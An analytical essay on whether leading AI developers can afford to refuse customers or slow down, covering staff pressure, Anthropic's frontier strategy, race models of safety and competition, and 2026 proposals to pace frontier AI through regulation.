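Staff pressure predicted Google's decisions better than money did. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) counts over 4,000 signatures on the 2018 petition against Maven, roughly four times as many employees as objected to the classified deal in 2026. Google gave way only in 2018. People a company doesn't depend on have less influence. Guido Reichstadter, an activist, went on hunger strike in 2025 to demand that Anthropic pause, and the same study found no report of any dialogue with the company in 30 days. Staff can also push the other way, as OpenAI's did when they forced the board to take Altman back. Employees who own shares may not want an expensive refusal.

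Publicity explains the timing of some decisions, such as Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 and OpenAI's amendment of its Pentagon contract. It doesn't explain why Affectiva refused an offer nobody else knew about, or why Google announced the end of its weapons pledge on its own website. Publicity may work best on companies that already have a rule but aren't enforcing it, as was true of Microsoft.

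Leaders' convictions could explain most of the outcomes in the table, including both of Anthropic's decisions in February. Amodei objected to the two military uses, and the company's leaders didn't think it should pause on its own. But we usually infer leaders' beliefs from their decisions, which makes the explanation circular. Convictions can predict a decision only if there is evidence of them from before it was made.

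Such evidence exists in a few cases. Affectiva's founders say they ruled out most surveillance work two years before the offer came, but they gave that account long afterwards. Google's internal emails show that its sales team and a senior executive were interested in military work. Anthropic warned in early versions of its policy that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't match them. An outsider could have used only Anthropic's warning to predict what the company would do, because the other evidence wasn't published in advance.

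## What the cases mean for the strategy of staying at the frontier

Affectiva turned down surveillance money without leading any market, but advocates of the frontier strategy have other reasons to build the most advanced AI besides being able to afford such refusals.

### What the strategy assumes

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's early case for staying at the frontier. Anthropic argued that the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that nobody can show that large models are dangerous without studying them. Paying for access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers need to examine a model's inner workings and retrain it. Anthropic admitted that this work could speed up dangerous technology and called the choice a "difficult trade-off".

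In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to less careful ones. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, says that safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. The 2023 statement doesn't argue that sales should pay for safety research, but a company that needs frontier models still has to find the money for them.

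The whole strategy comes down to six premises.

| | Premise | Does it depend on slack? | Does it depend on a lead or dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone will build very powerful AI even if careful developers don't | No | No |
| 2 | Important safety research needs the most advanced models | Yes, to pay for them | Only on being near the front |
| 3 | Selling the models pays for the research | No, sales should create slack | Only on having models good enough to sell |
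| 4 | A leading developer can influence its rivals' practices and the law | No | Yes, for the full effect |
| 5 | A developer that is ahead can slow down when the danger grows | Yes | Yes, on a capability lead |
| 6 | These benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up the race | No | A lead increases both the benefits and the harm |

None of these premises strictly requires market dominance. A capability lead matters much more, especially for the claim that the developer can slow down later.

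### Does a lead get spent on caution?

Anthropic's best example comes from before it sold a product. By Anthropic's account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only when the best public models had nearly caught up. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won much of the early chatbot market. Anthropic gave up a lead to be cautious, but it stopped holding Claude back once that lead was nearly gone.

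That delay lasted most of a year, while the training delay in 2026 was planned to last at least six weeks. The two aren't directly comparable, since the first held back a finished model and the second postponed a new one. But Anthropic had far less to lose in 2022, when it had no large customer base to keep. If success gives a company more to lose from each week of delay, it may become less willing to slow down just as it gets the lead that was supposed to let it do so.

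Leads are also too short for the alignment work they are meant to allow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A developer three months ahead that used its whole lead for this work would get between an eighth and a quarter of that time. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary, which is much longer than America's lead over China, let alone one company's lead over another.

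Anthropic has itself played down what one company can do with a lead. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that being ahead lets a developer slow down, unless the company means only short delays.

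The argument from research is stronger, but it supports being near the front more than being first. Anthropic worried in 2023 about safety researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". A developer six months behind still has models about as good as the world's best were six months ago. Amodei called current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well, so researchers could learn a lot from them before anyone builds the next generation.

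### Does the capital buy freedom?

New capital adds to a company's slack only if the company doesn't commit it. Suppose a developer raises $20 billion and signs $18 billion of computing contracts to keep up with its rivals. Its slack rises by only $2 billion, and it still owes the $18 billion if it later loses customers.

Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic can't afford for the AI market to stop being an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Anthropic's computing commitments partly support this, but they limit its freedom to accept permanently lower sales much more than its freedom to refuse one contract or wait six weeks.

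A smaller firm with diversified revenue could refuse a customer just as well, and perhaps better if it has no such contracts to pay for. The loss depends on whether the refused customer can influence the others. A firm with 100 equal customers loses 1% of its sales when one leaves. If that customer is a defence ministry and 20 of the others are its contractors, the firm could lose 21%. This firm would do better selling to hospitals and shops than to more defence contractors, even if they paid less.

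An advocate of the frontier strategy can reply that a small firm with no leading product has nothing to withhold. Its refusal may keep it from contributing to harm, but the customer already has better suppliers. This is a good reply when the question is whether the refusal prevents harm. But a leading product doesn't guarantee that a refusal will prevent harm either, since the Pentagon found a replacement for Claude within hours. Withholding a product works only while the customer can't get something comparable, so a company with a lead of a few months has that power only until competitors catch up.

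Advocates can also point to influence on rivals. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's size will help him influence the industry. In his November essay, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

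Amodei accepts that a developer could also set an example from second place, and Mowshowitz takes this as an argument against pushing the frontier forward. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. Influence therefore gives a developer a reason to be good enough to attract staff and customers, but a much weaker reason to be first.

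### Three models of safety and competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

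Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *d*/*e*, which gives:

**leader's safety = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1**

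With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Raising the lead to 0.4 cuts that chance to 60%, while keeping the lead at 0.2 and lowering enmity to 0.4 cuts it to 50%. A larger lead increases safety in this model, as the frontier strategy assumes, but so does less hostility between rivals, which doesn't require anyone to move faster. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that it grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

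The model treats the lead as given, so it can't show what a company would do to keep it. It also leaves out customers, investors and regulators.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the speed of the race more directly. Three identical developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while 5% always goes to safety. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds, so it accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by at least:

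***N* × *r* + *k* × (*N* − 1) × *p***

*N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *k* the advantage of arriving a month earlier (0.075) and *p* the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). For three developers, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, no developer gains on another, and together they accept any month of delay that reduces the danger by at least 0.25%.

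The period in the table runs from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
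| Common rule for three, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule for three, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under a common rule. These figures are not forecasts. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If it is 25% instead, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, so the benefit is much smaller but still large.

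The increase from 53% to 75% when a third developer joins is a problem for the frontier strategy, because Anthropic joined a race that was already under way. Defenders of the strategy can answer that every developer in the model is equally careful, whereas the strategy is meant to add one that is more careful than the rest.

Acting alone looks more promising in the model than it does to Anthropic. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is large, though it is only 27% of what the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize, rivals may speed up instead. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and income from customers, so it can't show whether the developer that slowed down would survive.

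*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. Tsoy assumes that a single AI provider invests in safety, then negotiates fees with several competing firms that use its model. The firms can add their own safety training, and they bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy found that competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but that the provider may invest too little.

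The provider pays for safety work before it negotiates. Suppose the work costs $6 million and saves its customers $10 million. If negotiation gives the provider half of the saving, it loses $1 million, although the industry as a whole gains $4 million. The provider has no competitor in the main version of the model, so dominance alone doesn't make it careful. In the model, minimum standards increase safety investment, but very strict ones can reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market.

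### Making refusal cheaper without dominance

A shared legal rule can remove most of the disadvantage of refusing. If the law bans a use, a company that declines it loses no business to rivals, and the customer has no reason to single that company out for punishment. If Congress had forbidden agencies to analyse purchased data on Americans in bulk, Anthropic wouldn't have needed its own limit on that kind of surveillance. But a national law doesn't bind foreign developers, and legislators may never agree with the company about what to ban.

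Developers could agree on limits among themselves more quickly, but competition law makes this risky because an agreement to delay better products can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that American officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by their overall effects instead of banning them outright, and suggests treating agreements on safety or research pace differently from agreements on prices or output. Any such agreement also needs inspection, because a developer that secretly speeds up while the others comply gains a lead.

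Procurement law could reduce the cost of retaliation. Congress could let an agency reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but require evidence of deliberate sabotage before the agency restricts the supplier's other business. In the affordability test, the invented company Large could refuse with $0.5 billion to spare if it faced no retaliation, even with the same cash and market share. Such a law would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it wouldn't help a company that wants to delay its own model.

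A company could prepare for delays by putting money into a separate fund that an independent trustee releases only during a pause. Anthropic faces an estimated $86 billion of costs in the year from October 2026. If it paused and lost half of its $68 billion in annual sales, it would be short by about $13 billion a quarter. A $13 billion fund would cover one quarter and take about a twentieth of the cash Anthropic had after its listing. The fund would stop managers from committing the money to more chips, but it couldn't restore the lead the company lost during the pause.

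These measures suit different refusals. Procurement law helps most when a developer refuses a powerful customer, and a pause fund helps most with a short delay. A long slowdown probably needs a rule that binds every leading developer.

### The pacing letter and Amodei's proposals

Many people at the leading companies have asked for something like that. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

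The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, not an immediate pause. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Since many of them work at the leading companies, this is good evidence that being ahead doesn't make people feel free to stop. Some signatories work elsewhere, including John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who owe their influence more to their earlier work at OpenAI than to any lead their new companies have.

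Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, and then with the rest of the world. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That is some evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals, though an endorsement is easy to give.

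In November Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Lifland quotes its main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
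- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The AI Futures Project welcomed most of the plan but wanted a longer wait and a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research.

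A government with the power to block models could use it against a company it dislikes, which is a particular danger after the Pentagon dispute. Amodei asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland's group thought disputed judgements were unavoidable, but still preferred having the government weigh the risks to having companies weigh the risks of their own work.

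Being at the frontier gets a company a hearing, but it also gives politicians a reason to distrust what the company says. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had already reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and that they were becoming a political liability.

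David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, for example by keeping out competitors (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that in September Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. To discipline them, he wanted product liability (lawsuits over the harm a product causes) rather than a system of official approval.

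Some people who want regulation are also suspicious. Noah (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026) didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. In a shorter post, Karpf (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly meets the last objection by making the evaluators compulsory.

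The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's sales but half of a smaller developer's $100 million in sales. Exempting small developers would solve much of this problem, and Amodei's proposals target frontier companies.

Other parts of the plan don't look like capture. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

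The waiting period could help or hurt the leader, depending on how Congress wrote it. If it applied only to a model well ahead of all others, a rival two months behind could nearly catch up while the leader waited. If every new frontier model had to wait the same amount of time, the leader would be more likely to keep its lead.
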